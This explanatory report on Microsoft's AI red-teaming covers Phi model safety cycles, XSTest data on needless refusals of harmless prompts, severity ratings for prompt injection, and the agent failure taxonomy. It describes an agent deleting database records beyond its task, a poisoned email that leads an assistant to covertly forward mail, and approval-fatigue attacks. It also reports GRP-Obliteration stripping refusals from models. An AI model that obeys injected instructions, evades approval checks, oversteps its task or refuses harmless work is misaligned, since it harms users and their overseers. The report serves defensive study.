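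The next candidate model tells a bedtime story that leaves out the arrest. A tester then asks it to write the murderer's letter of apology and finds a problem to fix in the next round.

### The attackers

The AI Red Team based its tests on two kinds of user. The low-skilled adversary asks directly for harmful content, while the intermediate adversary knows some common tricks.

| Adversary | Single message | Conversation of five or eight turns |
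|---|---|---|
| Low-skilled | Asks directly | GPT-4 plays the user and keeps asking, through PyRIT |
| Intermediate | Adds a public jailbreak or an encoding such as Base64 | Gets the model to agree to several requests first, or escalates as in Crescendo |

Testers carried out the Crescendo-style conversations by hand. They also checked PyRIT's automatic scores and corrected the mistakes. All the Phi-3 tests were in English and covered subjects including phishing, hate speech, violence and current events.

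The two adversaries cover the most common ways people get harmful content out of a chatbot. They don't include an expert who spends weeks on one model, or someone who uses its public parameters to search for a string that jailbreaks it. The red team ran the same tests on three other open-weight models, Gemma 7B, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3, but Microsoft didn't publish the scores.

### How much harmful output fell

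Microsoft used a set of the red team's prompts to compare Phi-3 models with and without the safety training. On average, the trained models produced 75% less harmful content. Microsoft warns that the measured rates of harmful content are higher than they would be in normal use, because the testers wrote the prompts to cause failures.

The comparison is with models that had no safety training, so it doesn't show how much the repetition added. One good round might have achieved most of the reduction. Microsoft says that repeated rounds fixed many more risks than a single round usually can, but it doesn't give results for each round and says only that there were "several" rounds.

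Microsoft had also used the red team's findings to shape the training data, and it doesn't say whether it kept any of the test prompts out of training. If it didn't, the 75% figure partly measures how well the models learned from failures that were in their training data.

Microsoft compared Phi-3 with other companies' models on automated benchmarks. In Microsoft's internal benchmark, GPT-4 played a hostile user over several turns and then graded the severity of the replies from 0 to 7. The table gives the share of harmful replies. The first two columns count only replies with a severity of 3 or more, and the last counts replies with any harm.

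| Model | Continuing harmful text | Summarizing harmful text | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 2.9% | 14.4% | 15.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.7% | 10.0% | 12.3% |
| Phi-3-small | 0.3% | 11.0% | 10.7% |
| Phi-3-medium | 1.0% | 11.2% | 11.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 2.6% | 22.3% | 15.6% |
| Gemma 7B | 1.3% | 10.3% | 11.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.3% | 8.2% | 13.0% |

The Phi-3 models did clearly better than Mistral 7B and about as well as Gemma and Llama 3. Their jailbreak rates were only a few points lower than that of Phi-2, Microsoft's previous small model. That is much less than the 75% improvement on the red team's own prompts, though Phi-2 is a different model and the two tests aren't directly comparable.

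Two public benchmarks, ToxiGen and DecodingTrust, mostly test whether a model recognizes harmful text, which is a different skill from avoiding writing it. All three Phi-3 models beat Mistral and Gemma on ToxiGen, which tests hate speech detection. No model scored best on every DecodingTrust test. On its fairness test, which checks whether answers stay the same when only a trait such as gender changes, Phi-3-small scored 0.589 and Gemma scored 0.950.

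### Needless refusals

A model that refused everything would do very well on most of these tests. XSTest, a public benchmark, checks for excessive refusal with 200 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones that may sound alarming, such as a question about how to "kill" a Python process.

| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| Phi-3-mini | 75.0% | 23.2% |
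| Phi-3-small | 96.5% | 26.4% |
| Phi-3-medium | 79.0% | 12.4% |
| Gemma 7B | 95.5% | 21.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 81.5% | 2.4% |

Phi-2 refused almost nothing. Phi-3-small refused nearly all the harmful prompts, but also 66 of the 250 harmless ones. Microsoft describes this as a known trade-off and says that Llama 3 "slightly outperforms" Phi-3-medium. That understates the difference, since Phi-3-medium refused 31 harmless prompts while Llama 3 refused 6 and also refused more of the harmful ones. Llama 3's result shows that safety didn't require Phi-3 to refuse so many harmless prompts.

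Later versions refused more harmful prompts without refusing more harmless ones. Across Phi-3-mini, Phi-3.5-mini and Phi-4-Mini, which all have 3.8 billion parameters, the refusal rate for harmful prompts rose from 75% to 87% and then 93.5%, while the rate for harmless prompts fell slightly, from 23.2% to 21.2% and then 20.8%. If the scoring stayed the same, the cycle did more than make the models refuse more often in general, but Phi-4-Mini still refused about one harmless prompt in five.

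XSTest measures only refusals. Microsoft also monitored the general quality of Phi-3's answers during safety training, but it didn't publish scores from before and after, so it is unclear how the training affected the models' usefulness for ordinary work.

### Carrying over to other languages

In August 2024 Microsoft released Phi-3.5, which it had optimized for several languages. The AI Red Team had fluent speakers attack the larger version, Phi-3.5-MoE, by hand in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English. They translated the same direct requests into each language, added well-known jailbreaks, and tried role-play over several turns.

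The model behaved similarly in all four languages. It usually refused direct requests for harmful content and resisted common jailbreaks. It refused slightly more often in English, but the testers found no significant difference in the amount of harmful content it produced. It often refused in English even when the request was in another language. This suggests that safety training in English had largely carried over to the other three. In every language, however, testers could use role-play over several turns to get sexual and violent content, fake news and hate speech from the model.

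However, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch all have plenty of text for a model to learn from. The red team did not test extensively in languages with less text, and Microsoft warns that English safety training may not transfer as well to them. The team also had no version of Phi-3.5 without the English safety training to compare against, so it couldn't tell how much of the good behavior came from that training.

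Microsoft's automated tests found larger differences between languages than the human testers did. Phi-3.5-MoE continued harmful text in 0.4% of English tests and in 0.7% to 1.7% of tests in seven other languages. On another set of about 2,800 malicious prompts per language, it refused around 87% in French, German and Spanish, but only 71% in Japanese and 66% in Chinese. Mistral-Nemo, a model from another company, showed much the same pattern, so the translated prompts or the GPT-4 judge may account for some of the gap.

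The next generation of models provided better evidence of how far safety training in English carries over to other languages. According to the *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025), Microsoft used GPT-4o mini to translate its safety data into the model's other main languages, and then checked the translations. In English, which needed no translation, Phi-4-Mini gave harmful replies in 3.75% of tests, compared with 4% for Phi-3.5-mini. Across the seven other languages, the average fell from 6.6% to 3.9%. The two models differ in other ways, but improvement mainly in the languages with new data is what one would expect if the English training had carried over only in part. The rate in Chinese fell from 8.5% to 6.25% but remained the highest of the eight languages.

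Translation can extend this method to more languages, but only those the translating model handles reliably. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Microsoft, reports that safety training outside English is rare and limited to a handful of widely used languages. Most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of the world's 7,000 or more languages.

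### Phi-4

Microsoft kept the cycle for Phi-4, which it released in December 2024. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes a two-week exercise in which the AI Red Team acted as both ordinary users and attackers. The team found that Phi-4 behaved much like Phi-3, and further rounds of training dealt with several risky behaviors the team identified. Safety examples and examples that taught the model to admit ignorance together made up 1% to 5% of the data in each DPO stage.

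The team also tried an attack that neither of Phi-3's two adversaries used. They used Phi-3-medium's parameters to find strings of text that broke that model, then tried them on Phi-4, where they failed. This is mildly encouraging, but an attacker can also download Phi-4 and use its own parameters to search for strings that break it.

On Microsoft's internal benchmark, Phi-4's jailbreak rate was 7.3%, down from between 10.7% and 12.3% for the Phi-3 models. Its rate for continuing harmful text rose to 3.6%, from no more than 1% for the Phi-3 models, and was the worst of all the models compared. Microsoft's report doesn't explain the increase. Part of it may come from a change in the test, since Microsoft used GPT-4o to play the user and grade Phi-4, while the older models' scores match those it had published earlier using GPT-4. The same change may also account for part of the drop in jailbreaks.

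Phi-4-Mini gave harmful replies to 3.75% of plain hostile prompts but, surprisingly, to only 1.25% of the same prompts with a well-known jailbreak in front. Microsoft says the model seems to detect the jailbreak and become more careful. Phi-3.5-mini had given harmful replies to 7.5% of the prompts with jailbreaks, and a Qwen model of similar size to 14%. So Phi-4-Mini had become very good at spotting familiar attacks, which doesn't necessarily help with unfamiliar ones.

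A sister model, Phi-4-Multimodal, also accepts images and speech. Microsoft made its spoken safety data by running the written data through a text-to-speech program, and acknowledges that it didn't train the model against jailbreaks specific to audio. The red team found that Phi-4-Multimodal was more susceptible to persuasion and to manipulation of the context. Persuasion worked mostly in French and Italian, although the model's automated test scores in both languages were close to its average. Human testers had found a weakness that the benchmark missed, which is a good reason to include them in the cycle. The report doesn't describe a fix for this weakness.

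Microsoft addressed another of this model's problems without retraining it. When a tester asked the model to guess personal traits such as religion or medical conditions from a speaker's voice, it did so 27% of the time. Adding a system prompt that prohibited such guesses cut this to 0.4%. This is an easy fix for a company that controls the system prompt, but anyone who runs the open-weight model can leave the prompt out.

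### Reasoning models and the MAI series

Some newer models, including Phi-4-reasoning, which Microsoft released in April 2025, write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) mentions a minor decline in safety compared with Phi-4. Safety is difficult to measure in a reasoning model, according to the report, because the model may repeat a harmful question or consider an extreme case on its way to a harmless answer. A judge model can mistake this for harm, or lose track and miss a real problem. The report's safety section covers automated tests but no red-team round.

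The *Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B Technical Report* (2026), which covers a model that reasons about images, also focuses mainly on automated testing. It describes a mixture of public safety datasets and Microsoft's own examples, followed by automated red teaming on the company's cloud. The model gave unsafe replies in 1.4% of text tests and 4.5% of image tests. The AI Red Team had already found that an image-reading model obeyed instructions in a picture after refusing them as text, and a similar gap evidently remained. The safety section doesn't compare the model with others or mention repeated rounds.

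Microsoft trains its larger in-house models, the MAI series, differently. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a model with about a trillion parameters that learned to reason through reinforcement learning. Microsoft trained three specialist versions, including one for both helpfulness and safety, then combined them. Training for both at once addresses the needless refusals that XSTest exposed in Phi-3, since these are failures of helpfulness. Microsoft also trained the model without copying from other developers' models, whereas Phi-3's safety data contained answers from GPT-4.

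Although the training method had changed, Microsoft still followed the basic idea of the cycle with MAI-Thinking-1. It red teamed the model throughout development and fixed weaknesses before release.

Microsoft took a different approach with MAI Cyber 1 Flash, a cybersecurity model that has to answer questions about attacks that Phi would refuse. According to Microsoft AI's *MAI Cyber 1 Flash Model Card*, the company trained the model to forget material that could help with harmful tasks unrelated to cyber defense, such as building weapons. Refusal training leaves such knowledge in the model, where a jailbreak may reach it, while forgetting is meant to remove it. The model needs its security knowledge to do its job, so Microsoft protects that knowledge with monitoring and controls in the surrounding product instead. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance*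 announced a successor, MAI Cyber 2 Flash, in November 2026.

### What outsiders have checked

Almost all these results come from Microsoft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) reviewed the company's disclosures from outside, without attacking Phi-4 itself. It gave Microsoft credit for publishing the results of Phi-4's red teaming, but not for its safety evaluations, because they didn't cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Hundreds of outsiders attacked Phi-3 in Microsoft's email contest, but they were testing its resistance to prompt injection, not its refusals.

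### Does the cycle only fix what testers find?

The detective novel example shows how hard it is to tell how far a fix extends. After the first round, the model has learned to withhold the secret in bedtime stories, and perhaps to some extent in other stories, but testers can't know whether it will withhold the secret in a letter until they ask for one.

Suppose the testers have a 30% chance in each round of finding any given weakness of a kind they look for, and every fix lasts. After five rounds, about 17% of those weaknesses remain, so the testers measure a reduction of 83%. If a fifth of all the model's weaknesses are of kinds they never look for, about a third of the total remains after five rounds, and further rounds can't bring it below a fifth. The testers would still measure a reduction of 83%, because their prompts cover only the kinds they look for.

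Phi's history gives some support to the worry. The red team was attacking Phi-3 through long conversations in 2024. Role-play over several turns still worked on Phi-3.5-MoE, and manipulating the context worked on Phi-4-Multimodal. Microsoft may have fixed many individual conversations, but the general weakness persisted in later models.

Microsoft's AI Red Team, which tested the model, was at least formally separate from the team that trained it. The red team chose its own categories of harm, which didn't always match those in the training data. But both teams belong to the company that wanted to release the model, and both contributed to the paper that reports the 75% reduction.

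Using GPT-4 at several stages may be a more serious problem. For Phi-3, it wrote some of the model answers, generated the attacker's side of many automated conversations, and graded the internal benchmark. If GPT-4 failed to detect some kind of harm, both the training data and the test could have the same gap, and the scores would still look good. The red team's manual checks reduce this risk for its own results but not for the benchmarks.

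Outside testers, such as members of Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance, would help with both problems. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (December 2026) proposes combining companies' own tests, independent assessments and government testing, with more outside scrutiny as the risk grows.

### The case for carrying on

The main reply to these objections is that training a model for safety only once would be worse, because the model would have the same blind spots and its developers would be less likely to find them. A red team, unlike a fixed benchmark, can also add new attacks as they appear. Microsoft published the Crescendo attack in April 2024 and by July had described using the same approach on Phi-3.

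Defending against only the known attacks is also quite useful because they circulate so widely online. Phi-4-Mini rarely fails against public jailbreaks, so many people who copy them would not succeed, and inventing a new attack takes more work.

Fixes to open-weight models don't reach everyone. When Microsoft finds a weakness in a model it runs on its own servers, it can retrain the model and replace it for every user. With Phi, it can publish a corrected version, but the old one stays on the phones and computers of people who have downloaded it, and they can also train the refusals away.

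## How Microsoft classifies AI failures and rates their severity

When Microsoft tested Phi-3, the AI Red Team and the training team sorted harms into categories that didn't always match. Testers often need a list of failures that helps them decide what to try next, while engineers often need one that helps them decide which reported failures to fix first. Microsoft has published lists for both purposes, and in October 2026 it added one for companies that run open-weight models.

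### From the 2019 list to ATLAS

In 2019, Microsoft published its first list of the ways machine learning can fail. It separated failures that an attacker causes, such as a doctored image that fools a classifier, from those that happen on their own, such as a system failing in conditions its training data didn't cover. In November of that year, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) added guidance on AI to Microsoft's "bug bar", the scale its engineers use to decide how serious a security flaw is.

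The following year Microsoft and 12 other organizations produced the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, according to Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025). One of the 12 was MITRE, a US nonprofit that already kept ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. The matrix has since grown into MITRE ATLAS. Bullwinkel and colleagues' review of a hundred products uses ATT&CK to classify familiar results such as stolen passwords, and ATLAS to classify attacks on the model itself, such as prompt injection.

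ATLAS describes what attackers do, which helps testers but is less useful for deciding what to fix, because the same technique can cause very different amounts of harm. Prompt injection, for example, can make a chatbot talk like a pirate or empty someone's mailbox.

### How the Response Center rates a flaw

The Microsoft Security Response Center rates flaws by the damage they could do. Microsoft (2023) announced a version of its scale for AI systems in August 2023, so that outside researchers and its own engineers could discuss a flaw's impact in the same terms. It introduced three categories:

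- *Inference manipulation* changes a model's response to a particular request and leaves the model as it was. It includes prompt injection and input perturbation, which means altering a valid input, such as a photograph, so that the model gets it wrong.
- *Model manipulation* changes the model itself, for example through poisoned training data.
- *Inferential information disclosure* means using a model's answers to work out something private about its training data, its parameters or another user's input. If someone gets the same information from a badly configured storage account, Microsoft uses its ordinary scale instead.

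The severity levels are Low, Moderate, Important and Critical. For prompt injection, the current rating depends on whether the attack reaches another user and whether that user has to do anything.

| What the attacker can do | Severity |
|---|---|
| Take another user's data, or perform privileged actions for that user, with no clicks | Critical |
| The same, but the user has to click at least once | Important |
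| Only influence what the model writes | No rating |

For disclosure, Microsoft bases the rating on how confidential the information is.

| What the attacker works out | Confidential | General | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a certain record was in the training data | Moderate | Low | Low |
| A sensitive detail missing from a partly known record | Important | Moderate | Low |
| A whole record from the training data | Important | Moderate | Low |
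| A sensitive property of the training data as a whole | Moderate | Low | Low |
| The model's design or parameters | Critical | Important | Low |
| What another user typed | Important | Low | Low |

These ratings apply only if the attacker can be confident enough of the answer, and Microsoft doesn't say how confident is enough. Suppose a hospital trained a model on half of its patients' records. An attack that flags 60% of those records and 40% of the records that weren't used will be right only 60% of the time when it flags one. An attack that flags 1% of the training records and 0.01% of the others exposes fewer patients, but will be right 99% of the time when it flags one.

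Microsoft rates stealing a confidential model as more severe than reconstructing a confidential medical record that went into it. A stolen model may help an attacker plan further attacks on the service, but the ranking still seems odd because leaking the record harms a patient rather than mainly the model's owner.

### Three reports on the same morning

Suppose the Response Center receives a report that a user has jailbroken Copilot with something like Skeleton Key and got it to write a racist speech. The user hasn't reached anyone else's data or account, so Microsoft treats the speech as a content issue. It doesn't rate the severity of such issues and decides only whether they are in scope for investigation. In making that decision, Microsoft considers how detailed the answer is, whether the information is easy to find elsewhere, and how the user was interacting with the model. It also focuses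 on finished services rather than experimental ones.

Another report describes an email with a hidden instruction that makes Copilot send an employee's mail to an outsider. If this happens without a click, the flaw is Critical. If the employee first has to click a link in Copilot's answer, it is Important.

In the remaining report, an attacker has planted false documents in the training data for a Microsoft model, which now recommends a fraudulent payment site to anyone who asks about invoices. The attacker has changed the model, so this isn't inference manipulation. It would have been model manipulation under the 2023 categories, but the current scale seems to have no entry for that. Microsoft reserves the right to rate unlisted flaws at its discretion.

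The other ratings suggest a rating of at least Important if the poison makes an agent pay the fraudster after one click from the user, and Critical if the agent pays without a click. A bad recommendation is harder to rate because it could cost many people money, but the attacker has only influenced what the model writes, and prompt injection that does only that gets no rating.

### Why a jailbreak may not be a vulnerability

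The rule about jailbreaks follows from the usual idea of a security flaw as something that lets a person cross a boundary, such as the one between two people's mailboxes. Someone who jailbreaks their own chatbot only gets text on their own screen, and they could often have found the same text with a search engine. The rule probably has a practical reason too. Developers can rarely fix a jailbreak permanently, so if every jailbreak counted as a vulnerability, the Response Center would soon have a long list of flaws it could never mark as fixed.

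But the victim of a jailbreak may be someone who has never used the system, such as the colleague who receives a threatening letter or the people living near someone who has learned to make a nerve agent. Microsoft's list of content issues covers these cases. It includes both swearing and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that isn't readily available to the public. Neither has a severity rating, so the published scale doesn't rank help with a nerve agent above swearing. Microsoft's staff surely would, but outsiders can't check how they prioritize such reports.

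*Rethinking CVSS scoring systems amidst AI safety and security*, from the bug bounty company Intigriti, suggests rating harmful output by its consequences, on a scale that reflects each product, its audience and the worst harm it could cause. This would rate the nerve agent as more severe than the swearing, but it would make ratings harder to compare between companies.

The boundary between users is also less clear in an agent. *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, the AI Red Team's white paper on agents by Bryan, Severi and colleagues, describes a hypothetical user who jailbreaks an agent into rejecting all future requests. The jailbreak changes the agent's instructions, so the agent refuses to answer the next user's ordinary question. This affects another user, but it doesn't fit either of the two rated rows for prompt injection because the jailbreak steals no data and performs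 no action on that user's behalf.

### What a rating affects

The Response Center uses the ratings as guidelines for sorting reports and also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit. An Important flaw that anyone can exploit with a copied message might therefore need attention before a Critical one that takes months of preparation.

Bug bounties generally rise with severity, so outside researchers have a financial reason to look for ways to steal data rather than ways to get harmful answers. Microsoft says it welcomes reports about safety and harm to society, and that these reports help shape the severity scale. But researchers who live on bounties will probably still focus on data theft.

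### Failures in AI agents

The AI Red Team's taxonomy of agent failures, published in April 2025, is for people who design or test agents. It describes what each failure could lead to but doesn't rank failures by severity. To compile it, the team tested Microsoft's own agents, reviewed their code and designs, and interviewed outside developers. Staff from across the company, including the Response Center and the Office of Responsible AI, then helped refine the list. Some entries are failures that the team expected in future systems.

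Bryan and colleagues classify each failure as security or safety, and as novel or existing. A security failure lets someone read or alter what they shouldn't, or stops the system from working. A safety failure harms users or society, often without any attacker. Novel failures occur only in agents, while existing ones also occur in other AI systems but matter more in agents. The taxonomy's overview lists 27 failures.

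| | Safety | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Novel | 4, including unfair treatment when users compete for an agent's time | 6, including agents that impersonate other agents |
| Existing | 7, including hallucination and consent requests that users can't understand | 10, including indirect prompt injection and memory poisoning |

Most of the novel security failures occur only in systems with several agents. For example, in a system where agents vote on decisions, an attacker can swing every vote by adding ten agents with identical instructions. In one of the novel safety failures, an agent that schedules meetings for a worldwide company favors staff in the United States, so colleagues elsewhere have to work at bad hours. In another, an agent told to add records to an almost full database deletes all the old records to make room.

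The distinction between safety and security can be hard to apply. Bryan and colleagues class the deletion of the records as a safety failure, but they would probably call the same loss a security failure if an attacker had caused it. A team that counts its failures by type would have to agree beforehand on how to classify such cases.

The label "novel" can also mislead a team deciding what to test. Bryan and colleagues class indirect prompt injection as an "existing" failure, even though they think it is potentially the most significant one in agents.

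### One poisoned email

Memory poisoning is another existing failure. Microsoft explains that an outsider plants instructions or false facts in an assistant's memory, and the assistant later treats them as the user's own preferences. ATLAS lists it as technique AML.T0080.

Bryan and colleagues tested it on an email assistant that used GPT-4o and could answer a message, ignore it or notify the user. The assistant could store facts, past events and ways of working, and it decided for itself what to remember and when to look something up.

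The attacker sent a single email that looked like ordinary work but also told the assistant to forward later correspondence about the company's code to an outside address. The researchers then tested the assistant on 30 harmless emails, 10 of which were about code and needed a reply. The attack worked on four of those 10. On the other six, the assistant replied without checking its memory. When the researchers changed the system prompt to tell the assistant to search its memory before replying, the attack's success rate rose to over 80%.

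A developer might easily add the instruction to check its notes to make the assistant more useful, but in this case it roughly doubled the attack's success rate.

With only ten emails, the true rate before the change could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. The explanation for the increase is more convincing than the exact figures, because the researchers could see whether the assistant had searched its memory. They tested only one assistant and one model, now long out of date. They don't report trying any of their proposed defenses.

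The attack was also hard to notice once the researchers had reworded the instruction. At first the assistant often mentioned the forwarding in its reply, which would have exposed the attacker. With the new wording, it answered the sender normally and forwarded the messages afterwards. It handled unrelated email as well as before.

An attacker has to plant the memory only once. If each later email about code has an independent 40% chance of triggering it, the chance that at least one of the next five such emails is leaked is 1 − 0.6^5, or 92%. Bryan and colleagues suggest requiring an outside check before an assistant can store a memory, and having the system check the memory's relevance and accuracy before acting on it. The Response Center would probably rate a flaw like this in Copilot as Critical, because the victim's mail leaks without them clicking anything.

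### What a year of testing changed

Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) explains why the AI Red Team revised its list of ways AI agents fail in June 2026. Agents that operate a computer through its screen had become products. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) had become the standard link between agents and tools, and researchers had published 99 security flaws in MCP-related software in 2025. OpenClaw, a free toolkit for building agents, had spread quickly after its launch in January 2026, and a security audit soon found 512 flaws in it. OpenClaw's marketplace contained 336 malicious plugins, some of which stole passwords while posing as trading programs.

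The revision added seven categories:

| New category | What happens |
|---|---|
| Supply chain compromise | A plugin or tool description contains instructions that change how the agent behaves |
| Goal hijacking | Instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent to the attacker's goal |
| Trust escalation between agents | An agent claims a false identity or false permissions, and another agent accepts the claim |
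| Visual attack | Text too small for people to read, or hidden off the screen, instructs an agent that operates a computer |
| Session contamination | Something planted early in a session biases later steps, none of which looks suspicious alone |
| MCP and plugin abuse | A hostile server exploits the protocol, for example to override the behavior of a trusted server |
| Capability disclosure | The agent reveals its tools, the structure of its system prompt or its approval rules |

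The red team succeeded most consistently at getting around human approval. Testers sent users so many approval requests that the users stopped reading them, or split a harmful action into steps that each seemed too minor to review. In several cases, an outside input led to a serious result, such as stolen data, without anyone doing anything after starting the agent. Indirect prompt injection and memory poisoning were also frequent, often in combination.

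The 2025 taxonomy had classified all three as existing failures, so its list of novel failures was a poor guide to what testers would exploit most often. Microsoft says the tests disproved some of its predictions but doesn't specify which ones in the announcement. It also describes frequencies only as "high" or "very high", so readers can't tell whether human approval failed in half the tests or nearly all of them.

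The results lead to advice on how software should ask users for approval. It should write the request from the tool call itself, because a compromised agent might describe a payment to a stranger as a routine update. It should also show each part of a combined action and require stricter approval for anything hard to undo.

Several of the new categories overlap. A poisoned tool description that redirects an agent could count as supply chain compromise, plugin abuse or goal hijacking. The overlap matters little to a tester using the list to think of attacks, but it would distort any count of how common each type is.

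### Risks of open-weight models

Scovetta (2026) announced in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* a paper by Microsoft and the chipmaker NVIDIA for companies that run open-weight models. Markovic (2026) reports in *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* that the paper sorts 30 types of risk under five headings: cybersecurity, data protection, content, human and AI interaction, and bias.

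These categories combine the security and safety risks that the Response Center handles separately, which suits a company choosing a model because it has to deal with both. Microsoft and NVIDIA argue that open and closed models share many risks, and that open weights alone don't determine how risky a system is. The main difference is who provides the safeguards. A company that uses a closed model through an online service often gets the provider's filters and monitoring, while a company that downloads an open-weight model may get only the files.

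Someone may also have changed those files on the way. Fine-tuning a model, merging it with another or compressing it can weaken its safeguards without reducing its performance on ordinary tasks. A company that tested the model only on those tasks might not notice the weaker safeguards.

The paper therefore advises companies to "establish provenance before behavior", which means finding out where a model came from before testing what it does. A cryptographic signature can confirm that the received file matches the one the developer published. Behavioral tests can't confirm this, because they show only how the model responds to the inputs tried. Companies should record the integrity of an unsigned model as an open risk.

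A valid signature doesn't make a model safe, since a developer can sign one that was unsafe from the start. Fine-tuning the model also creates a new file that the original signature doesn't cover, so a company that fine-tunes it would have to sign its own version and repeat the safety tests.

### Where the lists disagree

OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security, publishes a list of the top ten risks for applications that use language models. The list gives developers a place to start and is much shorter than ATLAS, which covers attackers' methods in more detail. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes these and other lists as partial solutions and proposes a single framework to bring the risks together.

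The lists differ sharply over attacks that make a service reveal its system prompt. ATLAS and the severity guide of 0DIN, a bug bounty program for AI models, both include them, and OWASP's 2025 list has system prompt leakage as one of its ten risks. The Response Center does not consider them a vulnerability. But Microsoft's AI Red Team made capability disclosure a category in 2026, because many of its most damaging attacks began with the team finding out how the system worked, often just by asking it.

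A leaked prompt may do no harm by itself and still show an attacker which tool to abuse, so both views are reasonable. Microsoft's scale for Windows has a rule for a similar problem. When a flaw combines with something Windows does by design to produce a worse kind of flaw, Microsoft rates it as the worse kind. The AI scale has no such rule. If it did, a prompt leak that helped an attacker get into someone's mailbox could get the same rating as the theft it made possible.

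### Would two people give the same rating?

Microsoft doesn't publish figures on how often people who rate the same AI flaw agree. Raters could disagree even on the test about clicks, one of Microsoft's two seemingly simple tests for prompt injection. EchoLeak, the 2025 attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, needed no click, but the employee still had to ask Copilot a question. One rater might count that as normal use and another as user interaction.

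A more recent Copilot flaw raises the same issue. The security company Varonis found that a specially crafted web address could make Copilot run an attacker's prompt and leak the user's data. Microsoft fixed the flaw in August 2026. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026) calls the flaw critical. Under Microsoft's table, it would be only Important if the victim had to click on the address.

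Some flaws fit two categories. For example, an attacker might write a message that makes Copilot reveal another user's confidential question. Microsoft rates this flaw Critical as prompt injection that requires no click, but Important in its disclosure table.

Numerical scores depend on similar judgments. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System, or CVSS, converts a rater's answers to a fixed set of questions into a score out of ten. EchoLeak's two scores, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and from Microsoft, differ because of two answers. The standard CVSS 3.1 formula shows how much each of them adds:

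| Answers | Score |
|---|---|
| NIST's answers | 7.5 |
| NIST's answers, plus some ability to alter data | 8.2 |
| NIST's answers, plus effects beyond Copilot | 8.6 |
| Microsoft's answers, which include both | 9.3 |

If the raters had also counted the employee's question as user interaction, Microsoft's score would have fallen to 8.2 and NIST's to 6.5. The CVSS score for this one well-documented attack can therefore range from 6.5 (medium) to 9.3 (critical), depending on how raters make three judgments.

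Experts disagree about whether a new formula would help. *Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System*, an OWASP project, argues that CVSS is inadequate for AI, partly because a model's reasoning is unpredictable and hard to see. Intigriti thinks CVSS still works for many AI security flaws but falls short on harmful output. The EchoLeak scores somewhat support Intigriti's view, because the raters disagreed about how far the damage spread, which can be just as hard to judge in ordinary software.

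Severity labels from different programs aren't directly comparable either. 0DIN rates prompt injection from Low to High, while Microsoft's ratings for it go up to Critical, and 0DIN's High may mean much the same as Microsoft's Critical.

Microsoft could measure agreement with fairly little work by giving the same hundred old reports to several raters who can't see one another's answers. The AI Red Team has already compared PyRIT's automatic scores with human grades in this way. For harmful content, the raters would first need a severity scale, because two people can agree that an answer is in scope but disagree widely about how bad it is.

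## Tampered models: lost safety training and hidden backdoors

A jailbreak or prompt injection leaves the model unchanged, so the attack has to succeed each time. Altering a model's parameters, or weights, changes its behavior for everyone who uses that copy. In February 2026 Microsoft published research on how little it takes to remove a model's refusals, along with a method for finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that appear only when a certain trigger is present. In November it published two studies of backdoors in AI agents.

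### Removing refusals with a single prompt

In *GRP-Obliteration*, Russinovich, Cai and colleagues (2026) further trained 15 open-weight models, rewarding harmful answers to a single, fairly mild request for an alarming fake news story. The models had between 7 and 20 billion parameters and came from six families, including Llama, Gemma and Qwen. Afterwards, the models complied with many kinds of harmful request that were not part of the training.

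The most detailed results are for GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The table shows how often it complied with harmful requests on five public benchmarks. The last column gives the rates for a version altered with abliteration, an older method of suppressing refusals.

| Benchmark | Original model | After training on one prompt | After abliteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry-Bench | 13% | 93% | 70% |
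| AdvBench | 0% | 94% | 98% |
| HarmBench | 0% | 96% | 98% |
| JailbreakBench | 0% | 91% | 96% |
| StrongREJECT | 0% | 46% | 18% |

The older method did slightly better on three of the five, so the ability to remove refusals was not new. The new method needed far less data and had a clear lead on Sorry-Bench and StrongREJECT. "Empty" jailbreaks, in which a model agrees to help but writes nothing useful, score low on StrongREJECT. The altered model's 46% there suggests that many of its answers were less dangerous than the other scores imply.

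Sorry-Bench divides its requests into 44 categories, and the published percentages suggest that each category had ten requests. If so, the original model complied with about 58 of the 440 requests and the altered model with about 409. Compliance rose from 0% to 90% for malware and from 0% to 70% for terrorism. But the benchmark also includes categories such as medical and legal advice, where the original model already complied at least half the time and an answer may do no harm.

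The model lost little ability. Its average score on six general tests rose slightly, and its score on a set of math problems rose from 79% to 82%. The exception was a test of following precise instructions, on which its score fell from 69% to 59%.

Two experiments on Gemma models suggest why training on fake news affected responses to requests about malware. In one, the researchers asked a model to rate how harmful 100 requests were, from 0 to 9. After the training, the average rating fell from 7.97 to 5.96 and 93 requests got a lower rating, so the model's assessment of harm had changed as well as its tendency to refuse.

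The other experiment looked at the internal activity that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Removing this activity from the original model cut its refusal rate on 42 harmful requests from 100% to 29%, while removing the corresponding pattern taken from the altered model cut the rate only to 62%. The training had therefore shifted the pattern without erasing it. If refusals on many subjects share one mechanism, weakening it for one subject will weaken it for the others.

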